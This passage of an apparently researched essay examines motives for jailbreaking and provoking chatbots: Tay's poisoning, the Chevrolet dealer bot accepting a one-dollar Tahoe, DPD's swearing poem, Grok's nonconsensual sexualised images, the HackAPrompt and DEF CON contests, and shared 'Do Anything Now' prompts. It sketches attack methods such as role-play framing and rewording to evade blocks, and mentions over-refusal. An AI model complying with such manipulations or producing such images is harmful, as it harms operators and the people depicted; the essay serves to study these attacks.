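| Pasted or uploaded material they had not created | 39.3% | 34.9% |
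| Connected a chatbot to another program, such as email or a calendar | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |

None of these people needed to be attacking anything. But someone who puts an outside document into a connected chatbot could fall victim to an indirect prompt injection if the document contains a planted instruction. The figures are upper limits on this danger, because nearly all the material was presumably innocent, and the survey didn't establish whether people put outside documents into the same chatbot they had connected. They also date from 2024, and such connections have probably become more common since.

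Curiosity caused serious damage long before chatbots existed. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread itself between computers and disrupted much of the early internet. He wrote it, according to Inie and colleagues, "simply to see if it could be done". A court convicted him, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to enter computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to cause harm.

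## Mischief: making a chatbot misbehave for amusement

Mischief means making a chatbot misbehave for amusement at the expense of its operator or a third party. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot for a rude poem to embarrass the owner online. If the customer is angry and wants the poem as revenge for a lost parcel, the request is only partly mischief.

Making a chatbot misbehave can be funny in a way that getting a scam into the wrong folder isn't. A chatbot on a company's website speaks in the company's name, so when it is rude about the company, the company seems to be insulting itself. Operators also give many chatbots a persona, with a name and a manner, which users can try to break. Fortune (2024) reports that soon after Microsoft gave testers its Bing chatbot in February 2023, a newspaper columnist brought out an alter ego called Sydney that behaved like a moody teenager.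 Each reply also gives the user something new to use in provoking the chatbot.

### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing team launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Tay as a bot that imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman and used people's responses to refine how it talked to others. Anyone on Twitter could send it a message, and it answered in public. Tay's website said the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

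Some users organised to make Microsoft's chatbot Tay post offensive things, and reporters traced part of the effort to 4chan, an anonymous message board. They sent Tay inflammatory messages and exploited the fact that it would repeat a user's words on request. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* recounts that within hours Tay was repeating racist remarks and then producing its own. It denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler. Microsoft took it offline less than 24 hours after the launch.

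A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Lee added that Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

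Tay's offensive posts could have had several causes, although people often cite Tay as a warning about chatbots in general. When Tay repeated a slur on request, the user had written the slur, and the harm came from Tay posting it on Microsoft's account.

Learning from users is a different weakness. If Tay's replies to one person drew on what other people had sent it, a group could change how it treated everybody, an attack called *data poisoning*. Spammers can also file false junk reports to poison a spam filter that learns from them.

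Only the remaining posts, in which Tay composed an offensive reply to a provocation, show the risk of open conversation. Lee did not say in his apology how many there were.

Most present chatbots don't learn from the public in this way. Developers train the model before release, and it stays the same for everyone until the next version. Some products keep notes about a user, but normally only for later conversations with that user. A hostile crowd therefore can't quickly teach such a chatbot to insult other users. It will still repeat text on request, but usually in a private conversation. Tay is weaker evidence about the faults of today's chatbots than its fame suggests, but it shows that people will organise to provoke a chatbot when the result is public.

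### Insults to earlier assistants

People were abusing conversational software well before ChatGPT. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) searched 600,000 conversations with US customers for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5 percent of the collection, most of it sexually explicit. Earlier studies it cites found 11 and 30 percent. The 5 percent is a rough figure, since a keyword search misses insults that use other words and picks up some innocent remarks. The study also classifies questions about the bot's sexuality as harassment, though some people may have asked them out of curiosity.

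In *ConvAbuse* (2021), annotators rated how abusive examples from conversations with three systems were. About 20 percent of the ratings were in the abusive range, and 92 percent of the abuse was aimed at the system itself. The examples were collected for work on detecting abuse, so the 20 percent figure doesn't measure how common abuse is in ordinary use. Alana v2, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment than CarbonBot, which had no gender markers, or ELIZA, which had a female-sounding name but no female voice. CarbonBot and ELIZA received more insults to their intelligence. A system's persona thus seems to affect the kind of abuse people send it, although the three systems also differed in other ways.

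Insulting a chatbot is not an attack on it, because the user hasn't made it do anything its operator forbids. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) points out that standard content filters measure whether a message is toxic, but not whether the user is directing it at the assistant. Someone who asks for a translation of an insult might set off such a filter without any ill will, and a prankster can be polite. We therefore can't use these studies to estimate how many people will try to make a chatbot misbehave, but they do show that some people targeted conversational software long before it could generate freeform text.

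### A car for a dollar

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at electric cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), he wanted to see how general the bot was, so he asked it for a computer program, and it wrote one. His screenshots got thousands of likes and reposts on Mastodon, and within hours somebody had copied them to X, formerly Twitter.

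Others then tried to make the bot act against the dealer's interests. One got it to recommend a Ford. Chris Bakke told it to agree with whatever the customer said and to call every answer legally binding, then offered a dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. VentureBeat noted that the car's list price started at $58,195. Colombia One reported that Bakke's post had over 20 million views, though a view may mean only that the post appeared on somebody's screen.

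The bot came from Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers. Several hundred dealers were using its chatbots. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, learned of the prank from an automatic alert about unusual traffic, and Fullpath quickly shut the bot down on that dealer's site. Business Insider wrote that the deal wasn't legally binding, and nobody seems to have tried to collect the car. The known harm was the loss of the bot, some staff time and a lot of ridicule.

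The viral posts made the bot look easier to fool than it was. Horwitz said that the pranksters failed far more often than they succeeded and that "they were at it for hours". Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused silly requests and kept to the subject of cars. In a statement quoted in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath went further and claimed that it had "thwarted every attempt" out of more than 3,000 that weekend. The screenshots seem to contradict this, unless Fullpath was counting only attempts to steal the dealer's data, which it says the bot never disclosed.

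If 10 of 3,000 attempts to make a chatbot misbehave worked, the success rate would be about a third of one percent. Letting through that share of spam would be a decent result for an email filter, since ten unwanted emails do little damage. But a prankster needs only one good screenshot, and the public sees only the attempts that worked.

### A parcel firm's poem

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a pianist and conductor, was trying to find a missing parcel. The delivery firm DPD's support chatbot couldn't give him any information about it or a phone number for customer service. BusinessLIVE's *There once was a chatbot named DPD that could joke and swear* (2024) recounts that he gave up and asked for a joke, then for a poem about useless chatbots, and encouraged the bot to swear. The bot swore and wrote a poem that named DPD and ended with customers rejoicing at the bot's closure.

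Beauchamp posted the exchange on X on a Thursday, and by Sunday it had 1.1 million views. Digital Trends later reported nearly two million. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of its chat, which it said it had used successfully for years. It didn't announce what the episode had cost. Beauchamp still hadn't received his parcel when he spoke about it on television.

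Beauchamp simply asked for things that a general chatbot would normally provide, and the bot provided them under DPD's name. The poem wasn't dangerous, but it embarrassed DPD, partly because the bot had just failed to help him, so the complaint was true.

That also makes it a borderline case of mischief. Beauchamp enjoyed mocking DPD, but he had been trying to find his parcel and began joking only after the service failed. For him the poem was partly a complaint, and many of the people who shared it had presumably dealt with similar bots.

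### Free use of a shop's chatbot

Some people use a shop's chatbot as a free general assistant, for instance to write computer code. This is a jailbreak if the operator allows only questions about shopping, but the motive is a small gain more than mischief, because the user wants the code rather than to embarrass the operator.

Fullpath described its product as a limited version of GPT-4, for which OpenAI was charging ChatGPT subscribers $20 a month in December 2023. Anyone who got past the limits would have had a better model than the free ChatGPT without paying for it. Most people can now get a capable assistant for free, so they would save less by using a shop's chatbot, and its chat window is awkward to use for other tasks.

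The operator's loss is usually small too. If a shop pays its supplier $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer to a freeloader costs the shop one cent, and 10,000 such answers cost $100. Running up a serious bill would take an automated program sending requests around the clock.

It is hard to establish how much free use happens. The Autopian tested Fullpath's bots about a day after the first posts and found that they refused anything unrelated to cars, so it couldn't confirm that they had ever given largely unrestricted access to ChatGPT. There is better evidence for White's program, because he described the exchange to a reporter, but getting one program is more a test of the bot than a way to save money. Users have made similar claims about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Their screenshots can show at most that it sometimes answered questions unrelated to shopping, not that many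 people rely on it for free work. People can also fake screenshots, as they did with supposed conversations with McDonald's and Chipotle bots.

### The images from Grok

Users who amused themselves with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, did much more harm to other people. Grok has a public account on X, and in late 2025 users could ask it to alter a photograph that somebody had posted. It published the altered picture in a reply that others could see, including the person in the photograph. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis.

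In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the following nine, about 14 times as many.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of these images and another to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an overlapping 11-day period. It classed about 65 percent as sexualised and estimated that there were just over three million sexualised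 images in total, including those of men and children.

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives a total of 4.6 million images for the period, so each image in the sample represents 230. The Center therefore estimates that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of children. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

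Neither estimate is a count of illegal images. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear, without checking whether the person had agreed to the picture. Some users presumably altered photographs of themselves, as Musk did. But consent was clearly missing in many cases. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and The Guardian reported that nearly three quarters of them were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users coached one another on what to ask for, and some made their requests directly under pictures women had posted of themselves.

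At best, "play" describes only part of this. Musk's bikini pictures were jokes, and some users no doubt saw their requests that way too. But a man who replies to a stranger's photograph by asking the chatbot to undress her may want to humiliate her or to get a sexual picture. None of the counts included users' motives. The motive makes little difference to the woman, because the picture is public either way and she never chose to take part.

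It's also unclear how far these users were attackers. X's rules prohibited nonconsensual nudity, but Grok generally did what users asked without a jailbreak. Reuters found that it would produce sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company had removed the necessary safeguards or never built them. If so, the developer's choices explain most of the scale of the misuse, even though the pranksters made the requests.

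On 8 January 2026 X began allowing only paying users to create images with Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. The following week X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

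The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Mann (2026) explained in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By mid-October Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, but it had not issued even a provisional finding. It couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots, but the company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, restricted that service after Ofcom approached it.

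The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new rule as much as it needed to enforce existing ones. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services, but X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports.

### A few people or the right setting

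Psychologists and computer scientists have asked a similar question about trolling, which is provoking or upsetting people online for fun. In *Trolls Just Want to Have Fun*, Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus (2014) asked internet users what they most enjoyed doing when they commented online. Only 5.6 percent chose trolling, and these people scored higher on measures of sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. This suggests that trolls are a small group with unusual tastes.

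*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng et al., 2017) found that the situation also matters a great deal. Volunteers took an easy or a very hard test, to put them in a better or worse mood, and then commented on a news article after seeing either ordinary comments or trolling. Trolling made up 35 percent of the comments from people in the better mood who saw ordinary comments, and 68 percent from people in the worse mood who saw trolling. The 35 percent figure is high enough to suggest a broad definition of trolling, but because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, differences in personality can't easily explain the gap.

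The two findings are compatible. A few people may troll habitually while many others do it now and then, and a count of incidents doesn't distinguish the two groups. If 1,000 conversations include 50 abusive ones, those 50 could come from five customers who were abusive ten times each or from 50 who lost their temper once.

The setting seems to explain most of the chatbot cases. Beauchamp was dealing with a lost parcel and a useless bot, a situation close to the bad mood in the experiment. The crowd at the car dealer's site arrived after seeing other people's successes, and Grok's users could see one another's requests in public. A fourteenfold rise in nine days is hard to explain by an increase in the number of sadists, though new users and wider publicity may account for some of it.

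Tay fits this pattern less well. The organised users may have been few, but the bot posted publicly and repeated what they told it. In his apology, Lee mentioned XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, which Motherboard reported had never faced that kind of abuse. The two bots differed in audience, platform and censorship, so comparing them can't show what protected XiaoIce.

People may also behave worse because they think they are talking to a machine. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes Chorus, a chat service in which paid workers wrote the replies. One user, apparently believing that Chorus was automated, sent it sexual content, hate speech and threats over nearly three sessions. When the user realised that people were answering, they apologised and talked normally from then on. This is only one case, but it suggests that some people who abuse chatbots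 wouldn't treat a person the same way.

Fullpath said that pranks were "not normal shopper behavior" and began automatically banning people who attempted them. One reader of The Autopian, who had managed call centres for a decade, replied that pranks were absolutely normal. A ban can stop someone who keeps trying for hours, but it does little about an ordinary customer who tries once and takes a screenshot of a funny answer before the ban.

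## Reputation: what attackers gain and companies lose

A customer who posts a screenshot of a shop's chatbot being rude may want people to admire the trick or to think less of the shop. These motives are separate, though people call both "reputational". A customer who wants admiration would be just as pleased to have fooled any other well-known bot, while one who wants to hurt the shop wouldn't care whether the bot was tricked or was rude on its own.

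One screenshot can build an attacker's reputation and damage the company's, because it shows the user's message and the bot's answer under the company's name. A spammer who gets an advertisement into an inbox has no comparable screenshot to post. A picture of the inbox would show only an unwanted email, which most people have seen many times, and not how the sender got it past the filter. People would also attribute the email to the spammer, not to the mail provider.

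An attack on a chatbot can impress a wider audience than an attack on a classifier, because anyone who can read can enjoy a chatbot insulting the company that owns it. Researchers have long earned standing by fooling classifiers, but mostly among other researchers, since the audience had to understand why the attack was difficult. A classifier's label can still embarrass a company, as one from Google's photo software did in 2015.

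### An audience for jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users had found several kinds of jailbreak by the end of the day. A blogger soon collected the ones people were posting on Twitter. Most presented a forbidden request as part of a fiction or pretence, and the replies included supposed instructions for making methamphetamine and hotwiring a car. One reader thought some of the instructions seemed to come from someone who had only seen these things done in films. Accuracy hardly matters to an attacker who wants attention, because few viewers can tell a working recipe from a useless one.

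Other readers tried the jailbreaks, reported which ones worked and added their own. Within days, one reader found that prompts copied word for word from the collection no longer worked. If OpenAI was blocking them that quickly, people who wanted credit for a discovery had a reason to post it at once, before somebody else did or the prompt stopped working.

Earlier that year, Anthropic had paid 324 crowd workers to attack its models. Someone who browsed the published attempts found even the most successful attacks on the best-defended model boring compared with the ChatGPT screenshots. Workers whose pay depends on completing a task have little reason to make the result funny, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of an audience.

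Attention can also lead to work. Riley Goodside became known on Twitter for his experiments with language models, including an early public demonstration of prompt injection in September 2022, and the data company Scale AI hired him as a prompt engineer later that year. But one famous case is weak evidence of other people's prospects, and Inie and colleagues met few people who made a living this way.

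Security firms have a more regular use for publicity. Mindgard, a British startup, specialises in red teaming AI systems. Its researchers found that a slight change to a widely shared prompt could lead ChatGPT to produce gruesome and sexualised images that the prompt didn't ask for, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*. They reported this to OpenAI in May 2026 and, by Mindgard's account, got an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but they could get round the block with minor changes. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated and added protections. The researchers said further small changes still produced disturbing images.

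In July Mindgard gave the news site Axios an exclusive story about the same weakness in Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and it supplied a video of the jailbreak working. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, suspected that more testing would turn up material serious enough to bring police to the user's home. Mindgard sells testing, so an alarming prediction like this helps its business.

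Mindgard's findings could still be true despite its commercial interest. OpenAI's response suggests there was something to fix, and publicity may have sped up the fix, since the private report had brought only an automated message and a block that was easy to get round. However, OpenAI may have been working on a better fix before the BBC called.

### Two contests in 2023

Public contests offer recognition without embarrassing a particular company, so they are a way to separate these two incentives. HackAPrompt, an online contest organised by Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, asked people to make a language model output "I have been PWNED" despite its instructions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries sent more than 600,000 prompts to three models. The contest had ten levels of increasing difficulty and more than $35,000 in prizes.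 Nobody solved the last level, which accepted only emoji.

Participants could practise as much as they liked before submitting answers. About 7.7 percent of the practice prompts succeeded, compared with 83 percent of the submitted ones. As with the screenshots from the car dealer's bot, anyone who saw only the submissions would have thought the models far easier to fool than they were.

The scoring influenced how people attacked. Harder levels earned more points, but long prompts lost points, so participants had a reason to keep shortening a prompt that already worked. The reply also had to match the boast exactly, and some participants worked hard to stop the model from adding anything after it. A criminal wouldn't care about prompt length or an exact match. The fixed target let a program check each reply without deciding whether it was harmful, but it also meant that the contest measured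 control over the model's words more than the ability to obtain anything dangerous.

The generative red-teaming event at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, covered more kinds of failure. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt any of 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get its arithmetic wrong or make a false claim about a real person. The models came from eight companies, and participants weren't told which company's model they were attacking. They earned points on a leaderboard when human graders accepted a submission.

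According to the organisers' report (Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 2,244 participants took part in 17,469 conversations. Graders accepted about 2,700 submissions, equal to roughly 15 percent of the conversations. An arithmetic error counted as well as a leaked card number, so this figure is not a rate of dangerous jailbreaks. The time limit and the points also favoured failures that people could produce and prove within the session over harder ones that might take a week.

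The event hid the companies' names, which removed most of the reward for anyone who wanted to humiliate one of them, but people still queued to take part. This fits the evidence from the interviews and Dreadnode's platform that many people enjoy the challenge or want recognition for it. It is weaker evidence about people who want to damage a company, because the event offered them little.

### Showing up a company

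People who want to damage a company's reputation often look for political bias, hypocrisy or carelessness. In early 2023, users who had not jailbroken ChatGPT posted screenshots of it declining to write an admiring poem about Donald Trump but writing one about Joe Biden. The refusal was embarrassing because OpenAI seemed to be applying a rule to only one of the two politicians.

A pair of screenshots is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot may answer the same request differently the next time. Even a consistent pattern can mislead. One early ChatGPT user asked for stories about societies that accepted some disputed practice. The stories nearly always portrayed the practice as wrong and ended with reform, and the user at first thought this reflected the model's idea of a good society. But when the user reversed the request, the stories took the opposite view. Someone who wanted to prove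 bias could have made a convincing screenshot from either story alone.

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of historical people and got results such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Some users then searched for more examples to show that Google had put its politics ahead of accuracy. Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, and the following Monday its parent company's shares fell by more than 4 percent, though it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the pictures.

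A correct answer can embarrass an operator too. Trump introduced a US government chatbot in autumn 2026 and called it "damn good". Users quickly asked it questions that probably went beyond its purpose, and some of its answers seemed to contradict his claims, as Miraflor (2026) reported in *Is Trump's AI chatbot disproving his own claims?* If no rule forbade those answers, the users weren't attackers, although some presumably hoped for such answers.

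Campaign groups look for carelessness more systematically. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) describes a report by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about media, which found that protections OpenAI had promised for teenagers weren't working as described. In December the Center for Countering Digital Hate published tests of accounts registered to teenagers. ChatGPT gave a zero-calorie meal plan to an account set up for a 13-year-old. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the share of harmful replies rose to 82 percent after the researchers disguised the risky requests.

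The 82 percent figure measures how well the safeguards resisted deliberate evasion, not how often a teenager who asks openly gets a harmful reply. But a teenager with an eating disorder may well disguise a request. The group wants to put pressure on OpenAI, but the tests are also relevant to children's safety. Testers who set out to damage a company's reputation can still find something the public needs to know.

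### McDonald's and Chipotle

In spring 2026, social media posts claimed that a McDonald's support chatbot would debug code. One told people to stop paying $20 a month for Claude because McDonald's AI was free. Fast Company reports that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. According to Grok's summary on X, the bot was called Grimace, after a McDonald's character, and the claim had 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the images were probably fake.

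That account comes from one unnamed source, but no independent test seems to have contradicted it. By then the story had spread well beyond social media. The Croatian news site 24sata reported the story as fact in *McPROGRAMER McDonald's uveo AI chatbot za narudžbe, ljudi ga koriste za kodiranje* and warned that the failure contrasted badly with the company's ambitions for AI. According to a note at the end, the site used AI to produce the article.

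A nearly identical story had spread in March about Pepper, the chatbot that takes orders for the restaurant chain Chipotle. Posts showed it answering a programming question. A Chipotle spokeswoman told the trade publication CIO that someone had Photoshopped the viral post and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. CIO got no answer from the apparent original poster and described the example as unconfirmed. CIO did get similar behaviour from Amazon's bot, which wrote a short program and gave a recipe for spaghetti bolognese.

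Other reports contradict Chipotle. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treats the failure as real and reports that Chipotle had since fixed it. The article attributes one of the posts to the chief executive of Docket, a company it also recommends for testing such bots. He had a commercial reason to publicise a failure, but that isn't evidence that he invented one. It also isn't clear whether his post is the one Chipotle called fake.

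Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, reports that a developer, Maksim Soltan, connected his own software to Pepper and used it as a free language model. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, then built it into a programming tool in Chipotle's colours, and Chipotle changed its system to stop him. If this is right, Pepper could write code after all. The March image might still be fake, because someone can forge a picture of something a bot can really do. The McDonald's story is therefore the better example of a fabrication.

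Dezendorf told Wright that he got the idea from seeing the other posts go viral. If the first post was fake, as Chipotle said, it helped inspire a real attempt. He described the project as a joke and hoped that Chipotle would propose a marketing collaboration, but it hasn't. On his page, he predicted a lawsuit and added, "Worth it." The project had 824 stars, roughly equivalent to likes, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Legal experts thought criminal prosecution for using a public chatbot this way was very unlikely, but one thought it was riskier that he had invited others to do the same to other companies' bots.

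A forged picture of a chatbot's output can bring its operator the same ridicule as a real jailbreak, even if the operator has fixed every weakness in the bot. Better safeguards make a jailbreak less likely to succeed, but a forger only needs people to believe the picture, so safeguards hinder forgers only if the public knows about them. By the definition used here, a forger isn't an attacker, because they never make the system do anything.

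Freeform output makes a forged chatbot screenshot believable, because a chatbot could in principle have written almost any text, and people have already seen real bots swear and recommend a rival's cars. A forged screenshot of a spam filter's decision would also be easy to make, but it would show only the word "spam".

It is also hard to prove that a chatbot didn't write something. Someone who doubts a claim about a classifier can usually submit the same input to the same version and see whether the same label comes back. Chatbots usually vary their replies. Suppose a prompt works once in 50 tries. A journalist who tries it ten times will see no success with probability

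0.98^10 ≈ 0.82,

so most honest checks would fail even though the claim was true. Mindgard's answer to Axios was reasonable for this reason, but a forger could give the same answer. The operator may also have changed the bot in the meantime. Its logs could settle the matter, but the operator holds them and has an obvious interest in the result.

Even a genuine screenshot doesn't show how the company produced the words. In February 2026, Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking about its mother without provocation. The remarks looked like a language model going wrong, but according to CX Foundation, Woolworths said the likely cause was its staff's effort to make Olive more personable, and it removed that part of the script.

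### Whether embarrassment matters

Some people think that offensive replies are little more than a commercial embarrassment. In the debate over the release-day jailbreaks, they argued that the forbidden information was easy to find with a search engine, so a user who coaxed it out of ChatGPT had gained almost nothing. OpenAI had warned at the launch that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", so the failures didn't show that the company had lost control it claimed to have. If users had to go out of their way to get an offensive reply, the safeguards had largely kept such replies away from everyone else.

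CX Foundation applies a similar standard to customer service. It calls the Chipotle episode a minor embarrassment at most, because a failure becomes a crisis of trust only when it involves prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice.

The opposing view is that any failure to enforce a rule is evidence that more serious rules could fail too. Developers train a model to refuse insults and weapons instructions in much the same way, on top of abilities the model has already learned. One explanation offered after ChatGPT's release was that this training adds something like a patch over the places where users normally ask. A request made in an unusual way may miss the patch and still reach the underlying ability. If so, a user who gets a rude poem this way has shown that the patch has gaps, and another user may find one that leads to something worse.

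Whether the first view holds depends on what information the model has and what it can do. The argument about search engines was plausible for many of the answers in 2022, but a more capable model might provide help that a search engine wouldn't, which would make the same failure more serious. Rules on more serious subjects have also failed. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes the resulting calls for congressional oversight. The finding shows that people can get past a refusal on a serious subject, but the danger depends on how much the information would have helped a real attacker.

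The objection to the second view is that developers put more effort into enforcing some rules than others. A developer can use separate classifiers to catch requests about weapons but rely on training alone for politeness. Some embarrassing replies also break no rule. If DPD never told its bot not to write poems about the company, the poem shows that DPD forgot an instruction rather than that the model ignored one.

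Both sides therefore need to say how likely the embarrassing failure would have been if the graver rule were sound. Take a made-up case in which a shop thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot's rule against weapons instructions is weak. It then sees a rude poem. Suppose that users can get one from 95 percent of chatbots with a weak weapons rule, but also from 80 percent of those with a strong one. The chance that the weapons rule is weak becomes

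(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23.

The poem raised the estimate by only three percentage points, because most chatbots would have written it anyway. If a single method that defeats several unrelated rules exists for 60 percent of the chatbots with a weak weapons rule and 5 percent of the others, seeing such a method would raise the shop's estimate from 20 percent to 75 percent.

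Neither side is right about every screenshot. A bot swearing at a customer's request is very little evidence of whether it would help someone build a weapon. A harmless demonstration of a method that works across subjects may be more alarming than a much ruder reply, but social media rewards people for posting the ruder one.

### Which failures get fixed

If developers respond to publicity, they may fix embarrassing outputs before harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 users get a chatbot to swear and post the results, while 20 get help with fraud and keep quiet because they want to continue getting it. A developer who ranks problems by press enquiries will deal with the swearing first. Bad advice that sounds sensible may get even less attention, because nobody, including the user, notices that it is bad.

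Fear of embarrassing screenshots can also make a chatbot less useful. A developer can avoid many embarrassing replies by making the model refuse more requests, but it may then refuse to help a novelist write a murder scene. Refusals can also embarrass the company, since critics can post them as evidence of bias, as they did with the Trump poem.

On the other hand, publicity has brought serious harm to developers' attention, and the bias towards visible failures is weaker when someone looks for hidden ones. X restricted Grok's images after a public outcry over pictures of undressed women and children, and the tests of teenagers' accounts concern eating disorders rather than bad language. In these cases, journalists and campaign groups found victims or posed as vulnerable users, and so publicised harm that might have stayed in private chats.

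A public complaint can also lead a developer to block only the published prompt, since it can show a reporter that the prompt no longer works much sooner than it can remove the underlying weakness. Mindgard's researchers described roughly this experience with ChatGPT, where small changes to the prompt still worked after OpenAI had acted. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI divides its effort between such narrow repairs and deeper ones. Someone who attacks for reputation can get a second story by publicizing a narrow repair, but a fraudster whose own prompt still works has no reason to tell anyone.

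## From play to serious misuse: how far the two are connected

Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot probably mean no harm, but a few want help with fraud, hacking or worse. There are three common views of how playful jailbreaking affects serious misuse. One is that it is harmless and developers can ignore it. Another is that it serves as free testing, because amateurs find weaknesses before criminals do. The third is that it supplies criminals with methods, since anyone can copy a jailbreak that somebody posted for fun. The last two can both be true, because a developer and a fraudster can read the same post.

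### Play as noise

Dangerous attempts can be hard to find among harmless ones. The hypothetical chatbot with 250,000 playful attempts might also receive 100 from people who want to do harm. If software flags 90 percent of both, the developer's staff have 225,090 attempts to look through, and only about one in 2,500 is serious.

Sorting attempts by subject makes the serious ones much easier to find. Suppose only 1 percent of the playful attempts, but all of the serious ones, concern weapons or hacking. If the staff check those subjects first, about one in 26 of the attempts they see will be serious. But this helps only with attackers whose requests reveal their subject.

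The developer can't simply ban everyone who tries to get round a refusal. Grosse and Ebert found that about a quarter of weekly users in Britain had tried, so a strict ban would remove a large share of regular customers. Some play also does harm without any help from criminals, as when people used Grok to undress strangers in publicly posted images. Play is closest to harmless when the output stays private, such as a rude poem that the user never shares.

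### Prompts that people shared online

Play can supply criminals with methods only if those methods are easy to find and keep working for a while. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The 14 sources included Reddit forums, Discord chat groups and websites for exchanging prompts. Users of these platforms identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

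Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the users were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Most of the prompts circulated only briefly. Shen and colleagues sorted them by wording into 131 families. About 91 percent of the families had fewer than nine prompts each, and these circulated for an average of 42 days. The few larger families circulated for an average of 208 days. These figures measure how long people shared the prompts, not how long the prompts worked.

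The researchers tested prompts from the larger families on six models, using 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks got an answer 68.5 percent of the time. Five prompts succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. During that time, a criminal could have copied a working jailbreak instead of inventing one.

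The 68.5 percent figure makes the jailbreaks look more useful than they were, because GPT-3.5 answered 41 percent of the same questions when asked directly. The average jailbreak therefore added about 27 percentage points. The restricted subjects also included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, where an answer is often harmless. On lobbying, some models answered more often without a jailbreak than with one.

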